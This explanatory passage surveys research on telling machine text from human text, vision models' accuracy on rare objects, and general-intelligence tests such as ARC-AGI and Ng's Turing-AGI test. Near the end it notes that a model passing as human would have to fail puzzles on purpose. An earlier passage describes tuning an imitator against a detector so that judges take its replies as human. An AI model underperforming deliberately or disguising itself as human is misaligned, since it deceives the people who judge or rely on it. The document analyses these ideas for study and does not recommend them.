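Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) studied two generations of OpenAI's models in *Beyond pass or fail*. A judge can fail to tell texts apart because the texts contain no useful differences or because the judge doesn't use the differences they contain. To separate these explanations, the researchers measured both how much the texts differed and how well judges could tell them apart.

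People and models had answered questions about short stories, for example about why a character told a lie. The researchers used only correct answers, so that judges couldn't identify the machine by its misunderstandings. Each of 3,824 people read one story with one human answer and one machine answer. Some had to pick the human answer and others the machine answer. GPT-4 and GPT-5 did the same task, each judging answers from its own generation.

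The table gives the judges' sensitivity, which is 0 for a judge who guesses and negative for one who tends to get the answers the wrong way round. The highest sensitivity possible with the study's method is about 2.6.

| Judge | Whose answers | Asked to find the machine | Asked to find the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | GPT-4 | 1.36 | 1.10 |
| People | GPT-5 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 0.79 | −1.11 |
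| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 2.09 | 2.01 |

People found GPT-5's answers much harder to tell from human ones than GPT-4's. GPT-5 was far better than people at telling its own generation's answers from human ones, whereas GPT-4 was worse than people and usually picked its own answer as the human one.

GPT-5's answers were only slightly more like people's than GPT-4's were. Zhao and colleagues trained a simple statistical model on 12 features of the writing, such as length, punctuation and typing errors. It identified the source of 98 per cent of answers in the GPT-4 comparison and 93 per cent in the GPT-5 comparison. So people had difficulty with GPT-5 mostly because they missed differences that were still there.

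GPT-4's answers had been longer than people's, and this was the most useful clue. GPT-5's were about as long as people's, but had denser punctuation and fewer typing errors. Judges still relied on length and made little use of the new clues. Among those asked to find the machine, frequent chatbot users did better and were more likely to use the right clues. This suggests that some of GPT-5's advantage would disappear as people got used to it. A slowdown factor would also have to change with each new model, since people take time to adjust to changes in how models write.

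Nobody had told either model to sound human, so a persona prompt did not cause the change. But the comparison is between model generations rather than model sizes. OpenAI has not said how many parameters either model has, and it also changed the post-training. Judges saw only single written answers, and might have done better if they could have asked follow-up questions.

### Larger models as judges

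*Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested automatic judges on 557 pairs of real conversations from Jones and Bergen's five-minute games. In each pair, the same person had questioned one human and one machine, and the judge had to say which was which. The language models used as judges received no examples to learn from. The table gives each judge's score in its best setting, and the score for people comes from the original games.

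| Judge | Correct |
|---|---|
| GPTZero, a commercial detector | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 55% |
| People | 55% |
| GPT-4 | 48% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 40% |

Newer models were generally better judges than older ones, and larger models generally better than smaller ones from the same company. There were exceptions, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6, which did worse when it reasoned at length before answering. The best judges were newer than the machines they judged. Hager and colleagues warn that these judges may have seen text by those machines in training, which would make them better at spotting GPT-4.5 than at spotting a model of their own generation.

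The persona prompt made the machines harder to identify for language-model judges as well as for people. Without a persona, Claude Opus 4.6 judged 96 per cent of the pairs correctly and people judged 69 per cent correctly. With a persona, Opus's score fell to 59 per cent and people's to 40 per cent. Over the 271 pairs with a persona, Opus's score is better than chance, but the margin is small for a judge about a year newer than the machines.

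GPTZero, by contrast, was hardly affected by the persona. It looks for text to which a language model would assign a high probability, and slang doesn't seem to hide this. It did badly only on ELIZA, where it was right 59 per cent of the time, while Opus was always right. ELIZA's replies are obviously mechanical, but they don't have the statistical pattern of a language model's.

This may explain why the persona doubled GPT-4.5's win rate while Pagan and colleagues' descriptions of users didn't help. A persona changes features people notice, such as tone and attitude, but a classifier can use patterns they overlook. Simple classifiers had the same advantage over people in Zhang and colleagues' object task.

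### Whether the imitator or the judge gains more

The evidence that larger models are better judges is stronger than the evidence that they are better at imitating people. GPT-5.4 judged better than GPT-5.4 mini, and Claude Opus 4.6 judged better than Claude Sonnet 4.6. In these experiments, only Pagan and colleagues compared imitators of different sizes, and they found no benefit from the larger size of Llama 3.1 70B.

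Whether newer generations of models are harder to tell from people depends on the judge. People find newer models harder to detect, so progress has favoured the imitator in the usual Turing test, which has human judges. Machine judges, however, have improved faster than imitators that do not try to pass as human. Against an imitator with a good persona, the best language models did only slightly better than chance as judges, while GPTZero still did well.

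Longer tests also help the judge, and a two-hour interview could have about 22 times as many messages as a typical five-minute game. For a model to be as hard to detect in the interview as in the game, its reducible loss would have to fall to 1/22 of its original value. The published Chinchilla exponents imply that this would take roughly 500 million times as much computation, and the re-estimated exponents imply about 30 million times as much.

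Liu used similar reasoning to estimate that scaling up GPT until it could write human-like scientific papers would cost about 200 years of the world's economic output. He concluded that the first AGI will almost certainly not be a scaled-up GPT. But his estimate is for making a model's papers indistinguishable from a person's through scale alone, and a model could do good science while writing in a style that everyone recognises as a machine's.

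Developers also have cheaper ways to improve an imitator than making the model larger, and one is to use a judge as part of the imitator. Pagan and colleagues did this by having a classifier choose the most human of 20 replies. A developer could do the same with a judge as good as GPT-5.5 or GPTZero, or reward a model during post-training for replies that the judge accepts as human. The imitator would then improve whenever the judge did, at least until the judge's developers trained it on the new replies.

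## Whether larger models and more images close the gap in object identification

Extra computation slowly makes a language model's writing harder to tell from a person's. It also slowly makes vision models better at naming objects, but much more so for some objects than for others. Photographs on the web often show a few kinds of things, such as people, dogs and cars, and hardly ever show a great many other kinds.

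Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, measured this imbalance for 4,029 concepts, mostly objects, from standard tests. For each concept, they counted the picture-caption pairs in training collections where the picture showed the concept and the caption mentioned it. More than two thirds of the concepts appeared in very few pairs relative to the size of the collections.

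Gathering more pictures from the web may not change which concepts are rare. Udandarao and colleagues compared four collections of between 3 million and 400 million image-text pairs, which different teams had gathered and filtered differently. The same concepts tended to be rare in all four, with correlations in concept frequency between 0.63 and 0.97.

They also listed 290 of the rarest concepts, most of which appeared fewer than 2,000 times among 400 million image-caption pairs. Many are birds and aircraft that most people couldn't name, but the list also includes ladles, letter openers and eggnog. A child may see a ladle every week, but people seldom photograph one and name it in a caption.

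### How fast accuracy rises

OpenAI's CLIP, the best-known model that learns from captioned pictures, matches a picture with the label that fits it best. It scored 76 per cent on ImageNet without training on that dataset's labelled pictures, compared with at most 12 per cent for earlier models under the same condition.

Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, trained a series of similar models on up to 2 billion pairs from LAION, an open collection of captioned web pictures. They fitted the formula

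error = β × C^α

where C is the computation spent on training, and β and α are constants. Since α is negative, the error falls as C grows. For ImageNet, α was −0.11, so ten times the computation leaves 10^−0.11 ≈ 0.78 of the error and removes the other 22 per cent. The table gives this calculation for Cherti and colleagues' own models and for OpenAI's, on ImageNet and on sets of less usual pictures, such as sketches.

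| Models | Pictures | α | Error removed by 10 times the computation | Computation needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on LAION | ImageNet | −0.11 | 22% | 550 times |
| Trained on LAION | Less usual | −0.13 | 26% | 210 times |
| OpenAI's | ImageNet | −0.16 | 31% | 76 times |
| OpenAI's | Less usual | −0.24 | 42% | 18 times |

Scale therefore helped at least as much with unusual pictures as with ordinary ones. But the exponents for OpenAI's models are rough, because they are based on only three models. The formula also predicts an error of almost zero for a large enough model, even though some of ImageNet's labels are wrong.

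The best model in the series scored 78 per cent. Cherti and colleagues forecast that a somewhat larger design would reach 79.1 per cent if trained for as long on the same 2 billion pairs. Udandarao and colleagues later tested a model of that design, which scored 78.5 per cent, though it may not have trained for as long as the forecast assumed.

Increasing only the data or only the training time sometimes helped very little. Two small model designs did no better with 2 billion pairs than with 400 million until they had also trained for much longer. A larger design gained almost nothing from longer training on 400 million pairs, but improved clearly with 2 billion.

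OpenAI's models improved faster at classifying pictures, while models trained on the LAION collection improved faster at finding the picture that goes with a caption. Cherti and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the pictures used for training, since the models had the same designs and were trained in similar ways.

### A common object and a rare one

These scores are averages over many kinds of object. Udandarao and colleagues also worked out how accuracy on a single concept depends on the number of training pictures that show it. They found that accuracy rises in roughly equal steps each time that number is multiplied by ten:

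accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(number of pictures)

where b is the gain from a tenfold increase. The table gives the average accuracy for concepts with different numbers of pictures. The smaller design has about 150 million parameters and the larger one about 430 million.

| Pictures of the concept | Smaller design, 12 million pairs | Smaller design, 400 million pairs | Larger design, 400 million pairs |
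|---|---|---|---|
| None found | 16% | 52% | 60% |
| 1 to 10 | 26% | 52% | 59% |
| 10 to 100 | 32% | 57% | 62% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 46% | 61% | 68% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 57% | 71% | 77% |

Suppose, with invented counts, that the 400 million pairs include 5,000 pictures of teapots and 50 of samovars. If both objects are typical, the larger design will choose the right label for about 77 per cent of teapots and 62 per cent of samovars. On this curve, samovars would need 100 times as many pictures to catch up. If the builders simply gathered more of the same web pictures, they would need

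400 million × 100 = 40 billion

pairs to get them. An object with only five pictures would need 1,000 times as many, or 400 billion pairs.

Searching specifically for samovars would require far less collecting, since 4,950 more pictures would be enough. But the builders would first have to know that pictures of samovars were lacking, and then repeat the search for thousands of other things. Each tenfold increase also requires ten times as many new pictures as the one before. Going from 5 pictures to 50 takes 45 new ones, and going from 500 to 5,000 takes 4,500.

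The table also suggests that pictures of other things help a model identify a concept a great deal. Among concepts shown in 10 to 100 training pairs, the smaller design named 32 per cent correctly after training on 12 million pairs and 57 per cent after training on 400 million. This may be because a model that has learnt about urns, kettles and taps needs fewer pictures of samovars. If so, a larger collection would help a model identify samovars both by including more pictures of them and by reducing the number it needs, and the estimate of 40 billion pairs is too high.

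The comparison is rough because a concept with 50 pictures in the small collection may have thousands in the large one, so each row covers different concepts in different columns. The counts also miss some pictures. Accuracy was 52 per cent on concepts counted as having no pictures, which would be surprising if they had none, so some of those concepts were probably present but undetected. Udandarao and colleagues leave open how model size affects the gain from each tenfold increase in pictures.

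The main pattern held up in several checks. It could have arisen because common concepts are more likely to have training pictures that closely resemble the test pictures. To test this, the researchers studied a model trained on a collection of 200 million pairs after removing the 50 million most similar to the test pictures. Accuracy was lower, but it still rose by roughly equal steps with each tenfold increase in pictures of the concept. The same pattern appeared in a model trained only on 30 million computer-generated pictures and captions.

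### Whether rare objects are catching up

Udandarao and colleagues tested rare objects directly by collecting 130,000 pictures of the 290 concepts on their list and trying 40 models on them. Larger models had a smaller gap between their scores on ImageNet and on the rare concepts. Among models trained on the 2 billion LAION pairs, the gap was 25 points for the smallest, which scored 67 per cent on ImageNet and 42 per cent on rare concepts. It was 17 points for the largest, which had 17 times as many parameters and scored 80 and 64 per cent.

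Whether rare concepts caught up with common ones depends on the measure, because the smallest model had more room to improve on rare concepts. The largest model made 40 per cent fewer errors than the smallest on ImageNet and 37 per cent fewer on rare concepts. By that measure, rare concepts improved about as much as common ones and did not catch up.

Changing the training data had a large effect too. A model design with about a billion parameters scored 59 per cent on rare concepts when trained on LAION, and 72 per cent when trained on a collection that an automatic filter had selected for quality. Its ImageNet score rose by less than 6 points. The two collections may differ in size, so the filter may not explain all of the gain.

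Builders could also generate pictures of rare objects, but image generators learn from the same kind of collection and have the same gaps. When Udandarao and colleagues asked three versions of Stable Diffusion for rare concepts, they often got pictures of the wrong thing. The pictures of an ocarina, a small rounded wind instrument, showed no sign that the generator had learnt what one is. Generated pictures could still help with unusual views of familiar things, such as a teapot from below, if the generator can draw those views.

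Another suggestion is to have a language model describe the rare object, so that the vision model can match the description as well as the name. This resembles Harnad's example of the zebra. A model that has seen few samovars may still recognise one from the description "a tall metal urn with a tap near the bottom". The model would then be drawing on written text about samovars, which may be easier to find than captioned photographs of them.

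All these counts cover kinds of object but not poses or settings. A collection with 5,000 teapots may include only a handful seen from below, and Udandarao and colleagues did not study such combinations of object and view. If unusual views follow the same curve as unusual objects, a model will seldom identify even very common things correctly in some views.

### Accuracy on altered pictures and the pattern of errors

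Few people know the hundred or so dog breeds among ImageNet's 1,000 labels, so human performance on those labels isn't a fair standard. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* avoided this problem by using 16 everyday categories, such as chair, dog and aeroplane. In its tests, 90 people and 52 networks named objects in 17 sets of altered pictures, including sketches, silhouettes, and blurred or rotated photographs.

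The table shows how some of the networks did. The last column gives how consistent their errors are with people's, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect consistency.

| Network | Training pictures | Accuracy | Consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.3 million | 43% | 0.17 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.3 million | 56% | 0.21 |
| ResNet-50 | 940 million | 68% | 0.21 |
| CLIP | 400 million | 71% | 0.28 |
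| ViT-L | 14 million | 73% | 0.21 |
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 83% | 0.17 |

ViT-L scored 73 per cent, above the human average, and Noisy Student scored 83 per cent, well above it. Across all the networks, training on more pictures improved accuracy more than any change of design did. ResNet-50, for example, gained 12 points when trained on about 700 times as many pictures.

Although Noisy Student was the most accurate network, it was hardly more consistent with people than AlexNet, which had made neural networks popular for vision in 2012. People agreed with one another much more closely than with any network.

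The averages combine two patterns. On five of the 17 sets, including sketches, silhouettes and blurred pictures, people were still better than most networks, and the more accurate networks also made errors more like people's. On the other 12, the best networks had overtaken people, and the errors of more accurate networks were no more like people's. This makes some sense, because a network more accurate than people must get right some pictures that people get wrong.

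Of all the models, CLIP made the most humanlike errors, and the researchers tried to find out why. The number of training pictures was probably not the reason, since Noisy Student was trained on nearly as many. The researchers also had CLIP relabel ImageNet, but training a standard network on those labels did not help. Training on captions, as CLIP does, gave poor results with an older network design, so it seems to have worked only with the newer one.

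There is also evidence that networks share errors because they share training pictures. On sketches, two networks of different designs, both trained on ImageNet, had an error consistency of 0.74. Two networks of the same design had only 0.44 when one had trained on pictures repainted in the styles of various paintings. Ordinary collections may allow shortcuts that any flexible network will learn, such as recognising a kettle by the stove beneath it. If so, more pictures of the same kind would leave the shortcut in place, while pictures of kettles in bathrooms might remove it.

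### Shape and texture

Researchers measure reliance on shape with pictures that combine one object's shape with another's texture, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. They take the answers that match either the shape or the texture and calculate the share that match the shape. That share is 96 per cent for people and has been 20 to 30 per cent for most vision models.

*Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) reports that ViT-22B, a very large Google model trained on about 4 billion pictures, chose the shape 87 per cent of the time. This was the highest figure recorded for a vision model at the time, and it closed most of the gap with people.

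One version of ViT-22B also made errors more like those of humans than any earlier model did on the tests from *Partial success*. But the researchers had prepared three versions, for pictures of different sizes, and each led on a different measure. Another version was the most accurate, and the third came closest to human accuracy.

More pictures and parameters are not the only way to increase reliance on shape. *Partial success* tested networks trained on pictures that a program had subtly altered to fool them. The more of this training a network had, the more it relied on shape, although it had the same design and the same collection of pictures. These networks were also worse at coping with other changes, and turning a picture by 90 degrees cut their accuracy by 50 per cent. Relying on shape is therefore compatible with recognising objects badly. (It may even mislead a model about a teapot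 seen from below, whose outline is that of a plate.)

Many chatbots that accept pictures join a vision model to a language model, and enlarging the language model does not seem to have the same effect. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) compared several families of these models. A larger language model raised or lowered the reliance on shape by a few per cent. The largest models overall did not rely on shape the most, and OpenAI's GPT-4V was among those that relied on it least.

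### What a child learns from

Most of the networks that match adults on altered pictures have trained on between 14 million and 3.6 billion pictures. Huber and colleagues tested children on distorted photographs to find out whether people need as much experience. If they do, young children should do much worse than adults and improve steadily as they see more.

Children looked at each picture for three tenths of a second and then pointed to one of 16 icons. Some pictures had up to 35 per cent of their pixels switched to black or white. Even the youngest children did well. Huber and colleagues estimated how many "images" children of different ages had seen, and concluded from this that children need relatively little data.

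Any such estimate depends on what counts as an image. A five-year-old who has been awake for 12 hours a day has had

5 × 365 × 12 × 3,600 ≈ 79 million

waking seconds. At one image a second, the child has seen more than the 14 million pictures in the smallest of those collections, and less than a tenth of the 940 million in one of the larger ones. But one second usually looks much like the next, and a small child spends most of them in the same few rooms. The number of different scenes and objects must be far smaller than 79 million. Hardly any of those seconds come with a label, whereas each of ImageNet's pictures has one.

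Unlike a model trained on photographs, a child can walk round a teapot, pick it up and tip it over, so she may learn more about its shape from 50 seconds with one teapot than from 50 photographs of different teapots. This would explain part of the difference between them even if the child had no special ability to learn. It also means that adding more still photographs is an inefficient way to make up for the missing experience, even if it works.

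The comparison does show that at least one kind of learner can recognise distorted objects without billions of pictures, so not every possible method needs as much data as the networks do.

### The same answers by different means

A network could give the same answer as a person but use different parts of the picture to reach it. For example, one viewer may recognise a dog by its face and another by the grass around it. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2022) studied this in 84 networks trained on ImageNet. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), which presents the same comparison, divides a visual strategy into where the important features are and how the viewer combines them into a decision.

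More accurate networks used strategies less like people's to identify objects, even among the best networks. Fel and colleagues then devised a training routine that rewards a network for using the features that people use. It made networks both more accurate and more like people in their strategies. The trade-off therefore came from earlier training methods, and builders could avoid it by changing the training.

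*Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024) found a more favourable result for scale. It compared more than 600 models, trained under controlled conditions, with primate behaviour and activity in four visual areas of the brain. As models and image collections grew, the models' behaviour continued to become more like that of primates, but the similarity between their internal activity and the brain's rose at first and then levelled off. The paper predicts almost perfect agreement in behaviour at large scales, but this is an extrapolation beyond the models it tested.

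The results are compatible, because a model's answers can become more like people's while it relies less on the parts of the picture that people use. In a test, the answers matter most, because a judge who reads "train, track, tree" can't tell which pixels led to those words. Nobody would deny a machine general intelligence only because its internal activity doesn't match that of a monkey's brain. The strategy matters when conditions change, because a model that recognises dogs by the grass around them will stop agreeing with people when it is shown a dog in a kitchen.

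### Which parts of the gap have closed

Models have caught up with people in accuracy on altered pictures of a few everyday kinds of object, at least when people see each picture only briefly. Much of that success comes from scale, since training on more pictures had a larger effect than changing the models' design.

Larger models and more images have been slowly narrowing the gap with people on rare objects, but choosing better training images can help as much as using a much larger model. ViT-22B came close to people in its reliance on shape, although enlarging the language part of a combined vision-language model did not help. Human-like errors became more common on sketches and silhouettes, but not on most of the images where networks had overtaken people.

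Scaling alone cannot reduce the number of pictures a model needs, because it works by supplying more of them. By 2024 it had also stopped making models' internal activity more like the brain's, and networks that became more accurate on ImageNet relied on features less like those people use. The models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to what the largest current models can name. The curve for rare objects may still hold after the scores are out of date, provided that developers still depend on whatever people happen to photograph and caption.

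## Whether passing either test goes with general ability

A test can be good evidence of general intelligence even if a machine could in principle pass without having it. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the machines that pass also do well at many other things, and whether machines with broad abilities usually pass.

Success at closed-set object recognition does not go with general ability. Noisy Student, one of the networks that beat people at naming altered pictures, could do nothing else, and GPT-3.5 could discuss most subjects but couldn't see. Open-ended naming is harder to separate from other abilities because the systems that do it combine a vision model with a language model. But some models that named everyday objects fairly well had only about 8 billion parameters, and nobody has proposed that such models have general intelligence.

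### Skill that data can buy

Chollet (2019) argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that skill at a fixed task can't demonstrate intelligence, because developers can reach any level of skill by writing their own knowledge of the task into the program or giving it more training data.

In the 1970s, many people thought that chess required the whole range of human reasoning. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, but its builders found that they had learnt little beyond how to make a chess program. Skill at chess is still reasonable evidence of general ability in a person. Someone who plays well must have learnt the game, probably using abilities that would help with other things, while a machine may have got its skill another way.

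OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, learned from 45,000 years' worth of play. It beat top human players, but when OpenAI let the public play against it, people who weren't champions found within days how to beat it reliably.

Chollet's simplest example is a table that handles each new situation by giving the response stored for the most similar old one. With enough entries it could master any video game, but those entries would not make it better at anything unlike them. This table is more practical than Block's list of conversations because it doesn't need an exact match.

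Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks. The measure must account for what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the tasks differ from that experience. Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and learn ten unfamiliar card games. They end up equally good, but one needs 20 practice rounds of each game and the other needs 2,000. They would get the same mark on a test of skill, but the first is far more intelligent by Chollet's definition.

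Both tests look weak by this standard. A language model has trained on trillions of words before a judge tests it, and a vision model may have trained on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures. Chollet calls the Turing test a red herring because it relies on unreliable judges who have no clear definition of intelligence. He would also exclude object names from a fair test, since knowing the word "cat" depends on having encountered it before.

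This argument shows that a machine's success may come from its data. It doesn't show that a machine with a lot of data must learn new things slowly, which requires a separate test.

### A score for ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) measures breadth of ability instead of speed of learning. It defines an AGI as a machine that at least matches a well-educated adult in both the range and the level of its mental abilities. Its list of ten abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification that psychologists built by studying which test scores tend to correlate across people. Each ability counts for 10 points, and a machine needs all 100 to be an AGI.

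| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-4, with barely a quarter of the points, came close to passing the easier, two-party form of the Turing test. Judges took it for a human in 54 per cent of its games in one experiment. GPT-5, with little more than half of the points, passed the harder, three-party form, winning 59 per cent of its fifteen-minute games.

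Passing the Turing test earns no points in itself, and a machine that could identify objects perfectly but do nothing else would score at most 3 out of 100. Recognising common objects, including in distorted pictures, is one of five visual perception tasks. A machine gets 2 points for doing any one of the five well and 4 for doing them all well. Naming objects quickly earns 1 more point, under memory retrieval.

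The total depends on some debatable choices, as Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. They warn that a machine with 90 points and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, and they compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts. If they took this comparison literally and multiplied the ten scores instead of adding them, GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both get zero. But a blind adult would lose the points for interpreting pictures, so a full score can't be necessary for general intelligence. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' web page still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, which are now well behind the best models.

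### Good conversation and failed puzzles

Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to test learning with as little help from earlier knowledge as possible. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids of coloured squares. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In an invented example, the rule might be to fill every closed blue loop with yellow. The puzzles use no words and rely on ideas that Chollet thinks people are born with, such as objects, small numbers, and inside and outside.

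*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder set of puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the foundation that runs the tests gave these puzzles to members of the public with no special training, and at least two people solved each puzzle. But the human average was 60 per cent, according to eWeek's *New AI Benchmark ARC-AGI-2 ‘Significantly Raises the Bar for AI’*. GPT-4.5 scored 0.0 per cent.

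These scores came out in March 2025, the same month Jones and Bergen first reported that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73 per cent of games. The model that was best at passing for a person solved none of the puzzles, while people solve more than half on average. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 Leaderboard*, models of this type give a single answer without extended reasoning, which is a handicap on puzzles. But GPT-4.5 doesn't reason at length in conversation either, so it worked in much the same way in both tests.

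A system with broad abilities can also fail the Turing test. GPT-4.5 lost most of its games when it wasn't given a persona, although it knew just as much without one. GPT-4o, also without a persona, did no better than ELIZA, which can only chat. Zhang and colleagues found very little correlation between how well systems imitated people and how well they scored on ordinary benchmarks.

### Puzzle scores in 2026

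Newer models do not have GPT-4.5's difficulty with these puzzles. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 90.4 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, well above the human average.

The foundation had meanwhile released ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the grids with small turn-based games that have no instructions, so the player has to find out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. In the spring of 2026, the best models could hardly play, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores below 0.5% for both models. By September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two very different scores for a single model.

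| Model | Puzzles | Score | Set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | ARC-AGI-2 | 0.0% | One answer, no extended reasoning |
| Claude Opus 5 | ARC-AGI-2 | 90.4% | Maximum reasoning |
| GPT-5.5 | ARC-AGI-3 | 0.43% | Standard harness |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | ARC-AGI-3 | 7.8% | Standard harness |
| Claude Opus 5 | ARC-AGI-3 | 30.2% | Standard harness, high reasoning |
| GPT-6 Astra | ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% | Standard harness, maximum reasoning |
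| GPT-6 Astra | ARC-AGI-3 | 99.9% | Provider Adapter harness, high reasoning |

A harness is the software that shows the game to the model and sends back its moves. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and condenses the record when it gets long. What the harness keeps affects the score more than how much the model reasons. With reasoning switched off, Astra still scored 96.7 per cent in the Provider Adapter.

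Comparisons between models therefore have to use the same harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent that GPT-5.6 Sol scored in the Standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described how much Sol gained from keeping its reasoning and condensing its record.

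The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepts such settings if every customer can use them and nobody developed them for the test. That seems reasonable, since a person playing the games also remembers earlier moves. Each of these scores measures a model together with its set-up, as does a win rate obtained with a persona prompt.

Astra's result is also relevant to Chollet's definition, because ARC Prize counted how many actions each player needed. The foundation tested about 500 members of the public and calculated the median number of actions for each level among those who finished it. With maximum reasoning in the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. It learnt these games from less practice than people did, which is much closer to what Chollet means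 by intelligence than a high score alone.

But the count includes only practice within each game. If a developer had already trained a model on many similar games, some of that efficiency would come from the earlier training. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* considers such training a plausible explanation of Opus 5's improvement, since Anthropic developed the model after ARC-AGI-3's format became public. On a private collection of puzzle games, Opus 5 did about as well as two rivals. The same doubt applies to Astra, which came out even later. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is an AGI, and notes that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life.

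The gap between models' performance in conversation and on puzzles has therefore narrowed considerably, and may have closed for puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-2. Showing that one model can both pass the Turing test and solve such puzzles would require a three-party test of Opus 5 or Astra. Even if they passed, GPT-4.5's result would still show that a machine can pass a five-minute test without being able to solve new puzzles.

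### A judge who sets the puzzles

A defender of the Turing test can reply that judges could have given GPT-4.5 these puzzles. Turing's sample questions include a chess problem, and in Dennett's unrestricted test the judge may ask anything. Judges could easily type a grid by using a digit for each colour.

If people solve 60 per cent of the puzzles and the machine solves none, one puzzle is enough to ruin the machine's chances. The human solves it 60 per cent of the time and the judge then knows the answer. Otherwise the judge has to guess, so

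machine's win rate = 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%

With three puzzles, the judge has to guess only if the human fails all of them:

machine's win rate = 0.4³ × 0.5 ≈ 3%

People would probably do worse with typed digits than with coloured squares, so the true figures would be higher. GPT-4.5 would still almost certainly have failed.

The rules of the five-minute games left judges little room to pose ARC puzzles. A small puzzle with three example pairs and a new grid has seven grids, which take 700 digits if each is 10 squares by 10. Messages were limited to 300 characters, so the judge would need three of them, and a typical judge sent each player only about four. The largest ARC grids have 900 squares and would take three messages each.

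So GPT-4.5's failure counts against the short test but not the unrestricted one. Letting judges ask anything helps only if they use that freedom, because a pass is evidence only of the abilities they tested. In the five-minute games, judges asked about knowledge or reasoning in just 12 per cent of games.

The tactic would also stop working eventually. A model that solves 90 per cent of the puzzles would have to fail some on purpose, because doing too well would show that it wasn't a person. The puzzles would then no longer help the judge to tell the two apart. The judge would need another task that people can do and the machine can't, and might struggle to find one that fits in a conversation.

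### Days of work instead of imitation

In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, the computer scientist Ng (2026) proposes a Turing-AGI Test that keeps the Turing test's judge but drops the imitation. The test subject, either a machine or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access, a web browser and video-call software. The judge designs several days of work for the subject, such as training as a call-centre operator and then taking calls, with feedback along the way. The machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled person.

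Like Turing, Ng compares the machine with a human, excludes the body by running the whole test through a computer, and lets the judge choose the questions. Any fixed set of questions covers only a small part of intelligence, and developers tune their models to published benchmarks, at least indirectly. Ng's judge sets work without disclosing it in advance to the machine or its developers.

His test removes the need for deception because, in his view, the Loebner contests showed that fooling judges could depend more on faking typing errors than on intelligence. A machine may admit what it is and has no reason to hide its knowledge or play a bored teenager, so GPT-4.5 would gain nothing from its persona. A judge could include object identification by setting work that needs it, such as checking photographs for an insurance claim, but the test does not require this.

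The training period also lets the test measure some of what Chollet wants to measure, because the machine has to learn a job before doing it. But the test doesn't control for earlier experience. A model that had already read thousands of call-centre scripts would need to learn very little.

Ng doesn't specify how many jobs a machine must do. One job would be too few to show generality, since a program built for call centres might happen to be given call-centre work. If the machine had to do many different jobs and was compared with skilled professionals in each, it would have to meet a standard that no single person could. The judge could avoid this by comparing it with one capable adult who was learning the same unfamiliar jobs.
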